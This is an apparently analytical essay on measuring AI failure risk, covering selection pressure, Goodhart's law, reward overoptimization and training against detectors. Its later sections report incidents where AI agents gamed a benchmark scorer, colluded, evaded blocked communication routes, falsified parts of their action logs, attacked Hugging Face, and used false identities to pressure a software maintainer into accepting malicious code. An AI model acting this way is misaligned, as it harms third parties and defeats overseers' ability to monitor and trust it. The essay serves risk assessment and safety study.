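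Such a correlation would raise the failure rate in a fault tree for the two filters that each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both, but with a correlation of 0.391, about 4.5% do (0.01 + 0.391 × 0.09). Kohli measured the correlation on a different kind of task, so a company shouldn't copy his number, but it could test both filters on the same cases and count how often they fail together.

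### Consistent errors and adversaries

An error can be consistent without being adversarial. The model that gets the painter's birthday wrong 30 times out of 30 fails systematically, but if the reporters start checking dates in a parish register, it won't switch to mistakes they can't catch that way. The same is true when 15 models share a mistake.

High error-incoherence also doesn't rule out an adversary. A commenter on the critique of the Hot Mess study points out that the best strategy in many games is to randomise, much as Wiener's devil bluffs at poker.

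Shared errors matter more when a misuser is looking for them. If filters from two companies have the same blind spots, wording that gets past one may also get past the other. A company that measures joint failures only on ordinary requests could underestimate this risk, because misusers will look for prompts on which both filters fail.

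## Can training and search act as an adversary without intent?

A misuser who looks for prompts that get past two filters is running a search. A company can unintentionally run a similar search if it generates many answers and keeps the one that scores best.

Suppose a medical chatbot writes *n* candidate answers to each question and a scoring program picks the one to send, a method called best-of-n selection. One candidate in 1,000 recommends a dangerous dose, but in such clear and confident prose that the scorer ranks it above every safe answer. The chatbot then sends a dangerous answer whenever at least one of the *n* candidates is dangerous:

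P(dangerous answer) = 1 − 0.999^n

The table compares this scorer with one that can't tell dangerous answers from safe ones and one that always ranks the dangerous ones lowest.

| Candidates per question | Dangerous answers ranked highest | No difference in ranking | Dangerous answers ranked lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
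| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% | practically 0 |

The same model writes the candidates throughout, and nobody wants to harm a patient. A tester who read 3,000 random candidates would find about three dangerous ones and might approve the chatbot. But patients see only the selected candidates, so the tested answers aren't exchangeable with the sent ones.

This is adversarial pressure, because the chance of a dangerous answer rises as the company selects more strongly for high scores. But the company controls this pressure, unlike pressure from a misuser. If the company tests the winning answers at *n* = 100, it will measure a failure rate of about 9.5%, and that rate should hold until somebody changes *n*, the model, the scorer or the mix of questions.

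Selection can also mislead when the scorer has no glaring flaw. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) describes the optimizer's curse, in which picking the option with the highest estimate favours overestimates, even if each estimate is unbiased. If 100 answers are equally good and the scorer's errors follow a bell curve, the top score will be about 2.5 standard deviations too high on average. The patient loses nothing in this case, but the company will overestimate how good its chatbot is.

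### Goodhart's law

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

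In regressional Goodhart, the score equals the true quality plus some noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for lucky noise. An example in *Embedded Agency* (2019) is a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. If quality and noise are independent and both follow bell curves centred on zero, then

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance. If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. That is disappointing, but an answer that scores 6 is worth 3, so it still pays to select harder. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

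Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous because selection pushes the score into a range where its old relationship with quality no longer holds. For example, a scorer that has learned from ordinary answers that longer ones tend to be better may rate a 40-page reply to a question about aspirin above a shorter, better one.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measurement without changing what it is supposed to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters test scores without improving the pupils' learning. Good medical answers often cite studies, so a scorer may reward citations. Training may then teach a chatbot to add citations to bad answers.

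Only adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant repeat a story, with some doubt about its history, in which British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

Without an opponent, the harm from selection depends on how large the measure's rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further selection is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the distinction depends on the tail of the error distribution, and that long tails favour Goodhart's law. The medical scorer is a crude example of a bad tail. Only one in 1,000 of its scores is seriously wrong, but that score is high enough to beat every correct one.

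### How overoptimization grows

The best-known measurements of overoptimization come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers often train language models with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which they would prefer. Overoptimization occurs when raising the reward model's score eventually makes the answers worse.

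Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable values), whose scores they called the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the labelled pairs. They then selected answers using the smaller models' scores and measured how the gold reward changed.

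They measured how far selection had moved the language model from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n selection, it depends only on *n*:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward *R* roughly follows these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

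reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

In reinforcement learning, the developer changes the model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The constant α describes the initial gain from selection, and β describes how quickly overoptimization reduces that gain. Both constants differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model.

Invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3 show the shape of the best-of-n curve:

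| Candidates | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

With these values, a company gets the best answers by comparing 43 candidates. If it compares 60,000, it loses most of the gain, even though the smaller model's score for the winner keeps rising.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, which occurs when selection reaches answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Regressional Goodhart with bell-curve noise can't explain the decline, because a higher score would then always mean higher expected quality. Larger reward models had a lower β, which fits the extremal explanation. More training data also helped, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

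The decline was predictable, which is the most useful result for risk assessment. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to 60,000. However, KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning used much more of it than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization or overoptimization. A KL limit that is safe for one method therefore can't be carried over to the other.

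These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, which developers replaced long ago. The gold reward was only a stand-in for human judgement, so the curves leave out any gap between what people choose and what they want.

The same problem occurs in some newer methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

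Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much selection a given amount of data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of the two terms is smaller limits the gain. If data are the limit, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln *M* but raises the gain by only about 41%. Allowing more divergence than the data support risks overoptimization. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

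Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimizing a reward is much like choosing among random draws with noisy feedback, which supports using best-of-n as a simple model of training. But their theory assumes that true quality follows a bell curve, and it concerns average gains, so an assessor worried about one lethal answer in a million would learn little from it. Aouad and colleagues also mention a model by Marklund and colleagues (2026), in which an agent that selects from a very large set of outcomes has a high probability of causing a catastrophe.

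### How close is the nearest failure?

A measured failure rate can also roughly indicate how far a search has to go to find a failure. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, studied this in image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to notice.

Suppose a classifier labels a photo correctly. Engineers then add random noise to every colour value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the classifier gets one noisy copy in 1,000 wrong. If the failing images all lie beyond a flat boundary, only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A bell curve exceeds 3.1 standard deviations about once in 1,000 draws, so the boundary must be 3.1σ away. In general:

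distance to the nearest failure = −σ × Φ⁻¹(error rate)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle.

A photo of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 150,528 numbers. If random noise with standard deviation σ is added to each number, the small changes add up to a typical total distance of σ × √150,528, or about 388σ, from the original photo. The nearest failure is only about 3.1σ away, which makes it about 125 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is.

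A random change of length 3.1σ would almost never reach that failure, because nearly all of it would point in other directions. It would typically move the photo only about 0.008σ towards or away from the boundary. A search that can work out the right direction can reach the failure with a change of the same length. Lowering the error rate doesn't help much against such a search. If engineers reduced it from one in 1,000 to one in a billion, a random hazard would cause a million times fewer failures, but the nearest failure would move only from 3.1σ to 6.0σ, so an attacker would have to change the photo only about twice as much.

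The calculation assumes that the noise is independent and equally strong in every direction, that it doesn't change the correct label, and that the boundary is flat. Real boundaries aren't flat, but when Ford and colleagues searched for the nearest errors in several classifiers, most were about as far away as the formula predicts. In one example, with noise of typical length 31.4, 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photo were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula put the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

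One exception was a model for handwritten digits trained on attacks, which resisted small changes better but did no better in noise. Ford and colleagues explain that this model doesn't fit the flat-boundary assumption.

A related result holds for a boundary of any shape. If a classifier gets one noisy copy in 1,000 wrong, at least half of all noisy copies must lie within 3.1σ of a failure. This limits the distance from the noisy copies, not from the original photo. The exact distances also don't carry over to chatbots, since nobody can add a small amount of bell-curve noise to a word.

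Failure rates under noise can still be useful in security. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and found that none made the classifiers more reliable in noise. The developers could have run this fairly easy test themselves and discovered that something was wrong. But a good result wouldn't have proved that the defences worked, as the digit model shows.

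### Training against a detector

If developers include a detector in the training score, training selects for behaviour that the detector doesn't flag, whether good or bad.

A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer describes the danger in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns about advanced AI. Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, which operators notice in normal use, from hidden ones, which they don't. A driver soon notices a flat tyre but may not notice a flat spare until it is needed. Engineers can investigate and repair an evident failure, but a hidden one may make an emergency much worse.

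AI developers sometimes test for deception by giving a model a tempting chance to cheat in a simulation. The engineer argues that training a model to pass such tests also trains it to exploit them, so failures that were visible may become hidden. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but simple arithmetic shows why it is plausible.

Suppose a coding agent cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks, openly on 90 and in a disguised way on 10. A detector catches all the open cheating and none of the disguised cheating, so it misses 10% of cases. The company then penalises the agent for every alarm until the alarms stop. If the agent now does the 90 tasks honestly, 10 cases of cheating remain. If it does only 45 of them honestly and disguises its cheating on the other 45, 55 cases remain. Either way, the detector's miss rate rises from 10% to 100%.

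The training may still have been worthwhile, since the agent cheats less in both cases. But it would be a mistake to apply the old 10% miss rate to the new agent, or to treat the absence of alarms as evidence of honesty. Training can favor disguised cheating even if the agent has no intent to deceive, because disguised cheating earned a higher score than open cheating.

The company could keep a second detector out of training and use it only for a final check. But this protection weakens if the company responds to each failed check by training another version, because it is then applying best-of-n selection to whole agents. Suppose its method always produces an agent that cheats, and the second detector misses one such agent in ten. If the misses are independent, a cheating agent will pass after ten attempts on average.

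### Antibiotic resistance

The same thing happens with antibiotics, though no software or score is involved. Suppose a patient has a billion bacteria, of which 100 happen to resist a drug, and the drug kills all but one in a million of the others. After the first course, about 1,000 ordinary bacteria and all 100 resistant ones survive. The drug has killed 99.9999% of the bacteria, but the resistant share has risen from one in ten million to about 9%.

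If the survivors multiply back to a billion, the second course will kill only about 91% of them. After that, nearly all the survivors are resistant and the drug is nearly useless. These numbers are invented and leave out the immune system, which may well kill the 1,100 survivors of the first course.

Doctors can sometimes prevent this by giving two drugs at once. If one bacterium in ten million resists each drug, and the two kinds of resistance are independent, only one in 100 trillion resists both. An infection of a billion bacteria is very unlikely to contain even one. The same calculation supports using two independent detectors, but it fails if a single change can defeat both drugs or both detectors.

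Selection can't favour a resistant bacterium until one exists, just as best-of-n can't pick a dangerous answer that the model never writes. Making bad candidates rarer therefore helps, but if they become ten times rarer in the medical chatbot, the company reaches the same risk again when it generates ten times as many candidates.

### Does this call for a security mindset?

In Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superintelligent AI, argues that AI safety needs much the same habits of thought as computer security. He starts from Schneier's remark that good engineers think about how to make things work, while people with a security mindset think about how to make them fail. A bridge engineer needs to find one design that stands up, but a cryptographer needs a design that withstands every attack an opponent can think of. Even a long run of failed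 attacks doesn't prove that the next will fail.

Yudkowsky says that a powerful optimiser causes a similar difficulty even if it isn't hostile. Anyone who predicts what it will do implicitly claims that every other option would score lower. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, once suggested that an AI rewarded for finding better ways to compress what it observes would do science and create art. According to Arbital, it could score far higher by building machines that send it encrypted strings of zeros and then reveal the key. The data would look random until the key was revealed, then compress to almost nothing.

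Yudkowsky accepts that the analogy is imperfect, because an AI system should not be an adversary if its designers succeed. His first line of defence is to build a system that doesn't want to cause harm, with barriers only as a backup.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, disagrees in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He says most fields are unlike computer security and don't use its mindset. He thinks training an AI is more like raising a child, which parents don't normally treat as a security problem. He argues that systems in training don't face adversaries to the extent that computer systems do, although a finished model may have hostile users.

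Pope is right that an optimiser differs from an attacker. An attacker who wants to hurt patients will look for dangerous answers that pass, even if they don't score well. Best-of-n selection favours a dangerous answer only if the scorer overrates it, and discards dangerous answers that the scorer underrates. Developers also have control over an optimiser that they don't have over an intelligence service. They decide how long to train and how many candidates to compare, and they can stop, correct the score and start again.

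But the absence of an enemy doesn't lower the 63% in the medical example. The comparison with children is also weak here, because parents don't produce 1,000 versions of a child and keep the one that did best on a test. When a company selects that strongly, even a very small flaw in a measure may matter.

A commenter on the Arbital article separates two worries that the article tends to combine. The first is that a system will optimise the chosen measure too well, and the commenter finds it "pretty defensible" to prepare for this. The second is that training for one goal will produce a capable system that pursues another. The commenter considers this much more speculative and not obviously similar to a security problem. Yudkowsky replies that such a system might pretend to pursue the intended goal, and that checking for this resembles checking a code for weaknesses.

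The first worry is enough to justify part of the security mindset. Developers should assume that strong selection will find any high-scoring mistake within its reach, and look for such mistakes before increasing the selection pressure. They don't have to assume that training has any intent, and they can use measurements that would be unreliable against a human opponent. They need a curve showing how failures increase with the number of candidates or the amount of training, rather than a single failure rate.

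Such a curve could become unreliable if the system being trained began to manipulate its score deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

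## Do AI systems themselves respond to the safeguards around them?

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI deliberately tried to manipulate their scores, and hundreds of them attacked another company in the process. People disagree about what this means, partly because "responding to a safeguard" can describe different kinds of behaviour.

An AI system might behave differently when it recognises a test, as a bookkeeper may keep tidier accounts in the week when the auditors visit. It might work around an obstacle to finish its task, as a bookkeeper may borrow a colleague's password because the monthly figures are due and her own account is locked. Or it might pursue aims of its own against the people who oversee it, like a bookkeeper who steals and plans the thefts so that the auditors won't find them.

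To show that recognising a test affects a system's behaviour, researchers have to change whether the system takes a situation for a test, keep everything else the same, and see whether it acts differently. To show that a system works around obstacles, they can block one route and see whether it looks for another. Showing that it has aims of its own requires much more evidence. The harmful behaviour would have to serve something other than the assigned task, recur across different tasks, and continue in ways the system hides from people.

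Resistant bacteria are an adversarial hazard without having any aims, so an AI system could be one too.

### Recognising a test

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, counted covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that matters to the people a model works for. After they trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against such actions, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

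But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. This evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. Apollo and OpenAI also found causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested than when they didn't. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that better recognition of tests caused part of the fall to 0.4%.

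This is fairly good evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour, at least in those models. The 20.6% is harder to interpret because it depends on what the model wrote. A model may recognise a test without writing that it has, or mention the possibility and then ignore it.

Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. But recognising a test didn't make OpenAI's agents behave better in the incidents of July 2026. They knew they were in a benchmark and used a published paper about it to look for ways to cheat.

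In the same month, agents at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took harmful action against real people online. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether the agents thought they were in a fictional scenario. If they did, mistaking real life for a test may have made them behave worse.

In the simpler case, a system behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and assessors can calculate how much this weakens their evidence. If a company gives an agent 3,000 independent tests and it never misbehaves, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate in similar situations at about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. But if the agent recognised 80% of the tests, it would have passed those 2,400 however it behaves elsewhere. Only the other 600 provide information about situations it doesn't recognise as tests, so the limit rises to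 3/600, or 0.5%.

| Share of 3,000 tests recognised | Informative tests | Upper limit on the failure rate when the agent sees no test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 20.6% | 2,382 | 0.13% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 80% | 600 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 150 | 2% |
| 99% | 30 | 10% |

At a recognition rate of 20.6%, the correction is too small to worry about. It grows quickly as the rate approaches 100%. A company whose agent recognised 80% of its tests would need to run 15,000 tests to get back to a limit of 0.1%.

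The company also has to know what share of the tests the agent actually recognises. If the agent mentions a test in 80% of cases but silently recognises half of the rest, only 300 tests are informative and the limit is 1%. The unrecognised tests may also be unrepresentative. If they look like ordinary work because they contain no temptation, the company would learn little from even 600 of them about what the agent would do if it found somebody's password.

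All of this can happen without an adversary. The agent's failure rate in use may be stable, but the company measured it under the wrong conditions, as the newspaper did with its sports questions.

### What OpenAI's agents responded to

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The agents were supposed to work separately, without access to the open internet.

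Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use.

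Much of the trouble began with tasks that had no solution. OpenAI found in its technical report (2026) that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without using the specified weakness. They could have submitted it for full marks, but they inferred from the benchmark's paper that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI hadn't set up.

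A risk assessor couldn't have predicted the agents' behaviour by measuring OpenAI's real safeguards, because the behaviour depended on what the agents thought the safeguards were. Similarly, the attacker in Brown and Cox's example chose his target based on what he could find out.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining at the busiest time. By that classification, 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it, 89 cited solutions or records of earlier attempts, and most cited both. OpenAI puts more emphasis on stolen solutions.

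The difference matters because an agent is reacting to a safeguard when it studies the scorer, but to a difficult task when it steals an answer. METR's account seems more plausible, since the agents already knew how to produce the answers. But the investigators didn't have time to check the classification carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

The agents also got around a real repair. Since May, agents in training and testing had been leaving messages for each other on a shared software service, and in late June some of them took control of it. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI took the service offline, replaced it with a clean copy and blocked the routes it knew about. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to exchange messages.

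NIST would call this threat shifting, and it would not have shown up in a count of agents using the blocked routes. The clean copy contained none of the old messages, but OpenAI says the research model had trained while agents could still use the earlier message board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they weren't supposed to touch, and that this probing became more common as training went on.

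### Nothing to lose

Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors have since examined how the benchmark was scored. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian news report from October 2026, they found that an agent got the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or the scorer caught it cheating.

If success scores 1, and admitting defeat and getting caught cheating both score 0, cheating is worth a try however unlikely it is to work. If a cheat has a 10% chance of success, a penalty of just over one ninth of a point for getting caught would make admitting defeat the better choice. If the chance were 90%, the penalty would have to be more than 9 points.

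Some of the agents reasoned similarly. Some had already seen a flag that they weren't supposed to have, and they expected the scorer to fail them. Other agents urged them to join experiments that would probably ruin their runs but might reveal something about the scorer. One of them agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Scores can't fully explain this cooperation, because an agent with nothing to lose also had nothing to gain by helping. OpenAI thinks it grew out of legitimate training in which agents learn to work together using a tool provided for that purpose. If so, the agents learned a habit that went beyond their instructions but wasn't directed against anyone.

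### When a person is the obstacle

AISI's agents had a similar task but encountered a different kind of safeguard. The institute ran seven models 122 times on simulated computer networks, where each agent had to find a target such as a protected piece of data. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

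In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. A human maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent created several false identities to pressure the maintainer. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the change.

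At OpenAI, by contrast, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about how to evade automated checks but rarely about how to evade people. Hardly any people were blocking those agents, so the finding doesn't show that they would leave human oversight alone. In AISI's runs, a person did block the agent, and the agent tried to deceive that person. The models and tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that agents respond to whatever blocks their next step.

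In some runs, a mistake in AISI's instructions also made the task harder and led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed using only the permitted methods. But some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed, so an apparently impossible task can't fully explain the misbehavior.

Dividing 10 by 122 gives a failure rate of about 8%, but it would be unwise to use this figure elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The runs therefore weren't independent, and one unusual run may have caused several others to go wrong.

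### Do the agents have aims of their own?

Some of the evidence looks bad. Wijk and colleagues examined agents' transcripts and found that at least 20% of the agents were interested in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% falsified small parts of it. Agents often recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task. A search of all the transcripts found no agent that alerted a human, and only three to six cases in which one considered it.

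However, the agents did nearly all of this in pursuit of their task. In every case the investigators saw, agents explained their tampering as a way to fool the automated scorer. One agent refused to join the attack on ethical grounds. Another asked the group whether it could email a researcher for access to some data, but dropped the idea when told that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security). When Hugging Face locked the agents out, some simply waited for the service to return. AISI's agents never tried to break out of their test environment or attack the institute's own systems.

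An agent with lasting aims against its overseers would presumably misbehave even when its task was easy. OpenAI's agents mostly misbehaved when they couldn't finish their work, which looks more like an attempt to get around an obstacle. There is therefore strong evidence that agents work around obstacles, but only weak evidence that they have lasting aims against their overseers.

The evidence is weak partly because nobody has looked very hard. The METR investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also had no chance to test whether the agents would have gone further under other conditions. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to do this,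 and to trace misbehaviour back to the training that caused it. Without such tests, the lack of evidence for hidden aims isn't very reassuring.

### Malfunction or insider threat?

Many accounts treat these events as malfunctions. OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents together. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected a publicity stunt, but Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents.

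Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that three other companies, Google, Meta and Anthropic, traced similar incidents to test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet. In one of these incidents, described in SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, Mythos 5 read setup instructions that mentioned a nonexistent software package. It published a malicious package, which then ran on 15 real systems. If the agent thought the internet was part of the exercise, it may have been doing roughly what the exercise required.

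The best evidence for the malfunction view is a test that OpenAI built after the attack. When OpenAI gave a model the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym fell, in the best case by a factor of more than 100. That would be a large improvement for a single agent working alone.

It may not be enough for a large group. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would start an attack that others then join. Among 20,000 agents, at least one will almost certainly do so. If better instructions reduce this to one agent in 100,000, the chance that at least one starts an attack is

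1 − 0.99999^20,000 ≈ 18%

These numbers are invented, but OpenAI did run tens of thousands of agents at once. Of the 533 already on the message board when the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90% joined in. Adding up independent failure rates would badly underestimate a hazard that spreads this way.

The word "outlier" has also become harder to defend. By late September, according to Tom's Guide, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have bypassed their security controls or otherwise affected their websites. These cases could still be a tiny share of all its agents' runs, but there are too many to explain by one unlucky combination of circumstances.

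The alternative is to treat an agent as a possible insider threat. Companies that plan for insider threats assume that someone with a valid pass may misuse it, so they limit what each pass can open and watch how people use it. They don't need to know whether the person intends harm or is just in a hurry. The comparison suits AI agents fairly well, because OpenAI had given its agents shared login details for the service they later took over.

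AISI now similarly recommends that evaluators assume a capable model may go beyond its task, and that they limit in advance how much harm it could do. OpenAI called the attack an outlier, but it advises other organisations to assume that models may find unknown weaknesses and attack the systems meant to control them.

An insider threat model is easier to apply than Shah and colleagues' category of misalignment because it doesn't require determining what the agent knew. The agent that causes the harm may only be trying to finish its work.

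In practice, the two views differ most over what to do after a repair. If the attack was a malfunction, OpenAI could remove the impossible tasks, close the internet connection and measure the failure rate again. If the agents are more like insiders, OpenAI should do all of this but still expect them to try another route. The events of 5 to 8 July support the second approach.

The choice also affects how staff respond to a warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test, and the team on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. That makes sense if you think of the agents as software under test, because a test of hacking skill will produce activity that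 looks like hacking. If staff had traced the same scanning to an employee's account, they would probably have suspended the account before asking for an explanation.

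## Is misuse by a large population statistically predictable?

When a chatbot has millions of users, the number who succeed in misusing it each day can be fairly steady, even though each misuser chooses when to try, what to ask for and when to give up. A shop can likewise predict how much stock it will lose to theft without knowing who the thieves are. The chatbot company may therefore not need to watch each user as it might watch a suspicious employee, which would be impossible at that scale.

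### Steady totals from independent choices

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, and on any day 1 in 100,000 of them tries a particular misuse. If 1% of tries succeed, the average number of successes a day is

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 0.01 = 1

If the users act independently, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that are individually unlikely but have many chances to happen. With an average of λ, the chance of exactly *k* successes in a day is

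P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

When λ is 1, 37% of days have no successes, 37% have one, 18% have two and 8% have more than two. The company should expect about 365 successes over a year, and in 95% of years the total would fall between about 328 and 402.

Each misuser may still have a plan. The total number of attempts is steady because no single person accounts for much of it and because people have unrelated reasons, such as money, a grudge or boredom, so one person giving up doesn't make others more likely to give up. The company can therefore use a failure rate for this hazard even though every attempt is intentional. The rate holds only for the current users and safeguards, but with 100 attempts a day the company can measure it again after each change.

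### What breaks the regularity

Suppose someone posts a working prompt on a forum, and the success rate rises from 1% to 50%. At the same 100 tries a day, the average rises from one success to 50. Under the old distribution, even a day with ten successes should happen only about once in 25,000 years. The misusers are no longer independent, because they all use the same prompt.

If such a prompt circulates on one day in 50 and the company blocks it by the next, the long-run average is about two successes a day, and half of them happen on 2% of the days. A 60-day trial has a 30% chance of including none of those days. The company can check for clusters by comparing the variance of its daily counts with their average. The two are equal in a Poisson distribution, but here the variance is about 49. A record without clusters is less informative, since the first shared prompt may not have appeared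 yet.

Misusers may also move to weaker targets. After British banks made their cards more secure, criminals kept cloning them but withdrew the money from foreign cash machines that lacked the new protections. Losses from purchases made without presenting a card also rose much more than forecast.

The same could happen with chatbots. Suppose a new filter cuts the success rate of misuse attempts from 1% to 0.5%, and 60 of the 100 daily attempts move to a rival chatbot where 3% succeed. The first company's successes fall from 1 a day to 0.2, an apparent 80% improvement. But the attempts that moved produce 1.8 successes a day, so the total doubles from 1 to 2. The misusers could have used the rival all along, but they had no reason to look for it until the filter blocked them.

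A few capable people can also make a total unstable. An average of about one success a day could come from 99 amateurs, each with a 0.5% chance of succeeding per day, and one expert with a 50% chance. If the expert takes a month off, the rate halves. If three equally skilled people join her, it rises to about 2.5. The company would need to know how many different people are behind the successes, which is hard to determine if they open new accounts.

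### Why most possible attacks never occur

Attackers could exploit many more weaknesses than they do. Florêncio and Herley (2011) explain in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that someone who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit across all attempts, including the failures. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into its owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

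For example, if each name costs $5 to find, and one in 10,000 opens an account worth $1,000, the average gain is 10 cents and the attacker loses $4.90 per person.

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds little to its cost. Spam is scalable, whereas an email based on research into its recipient is not. Scalable attacks reach millions of people, but they are easy to notice, so they attract competitors and stronger defences.

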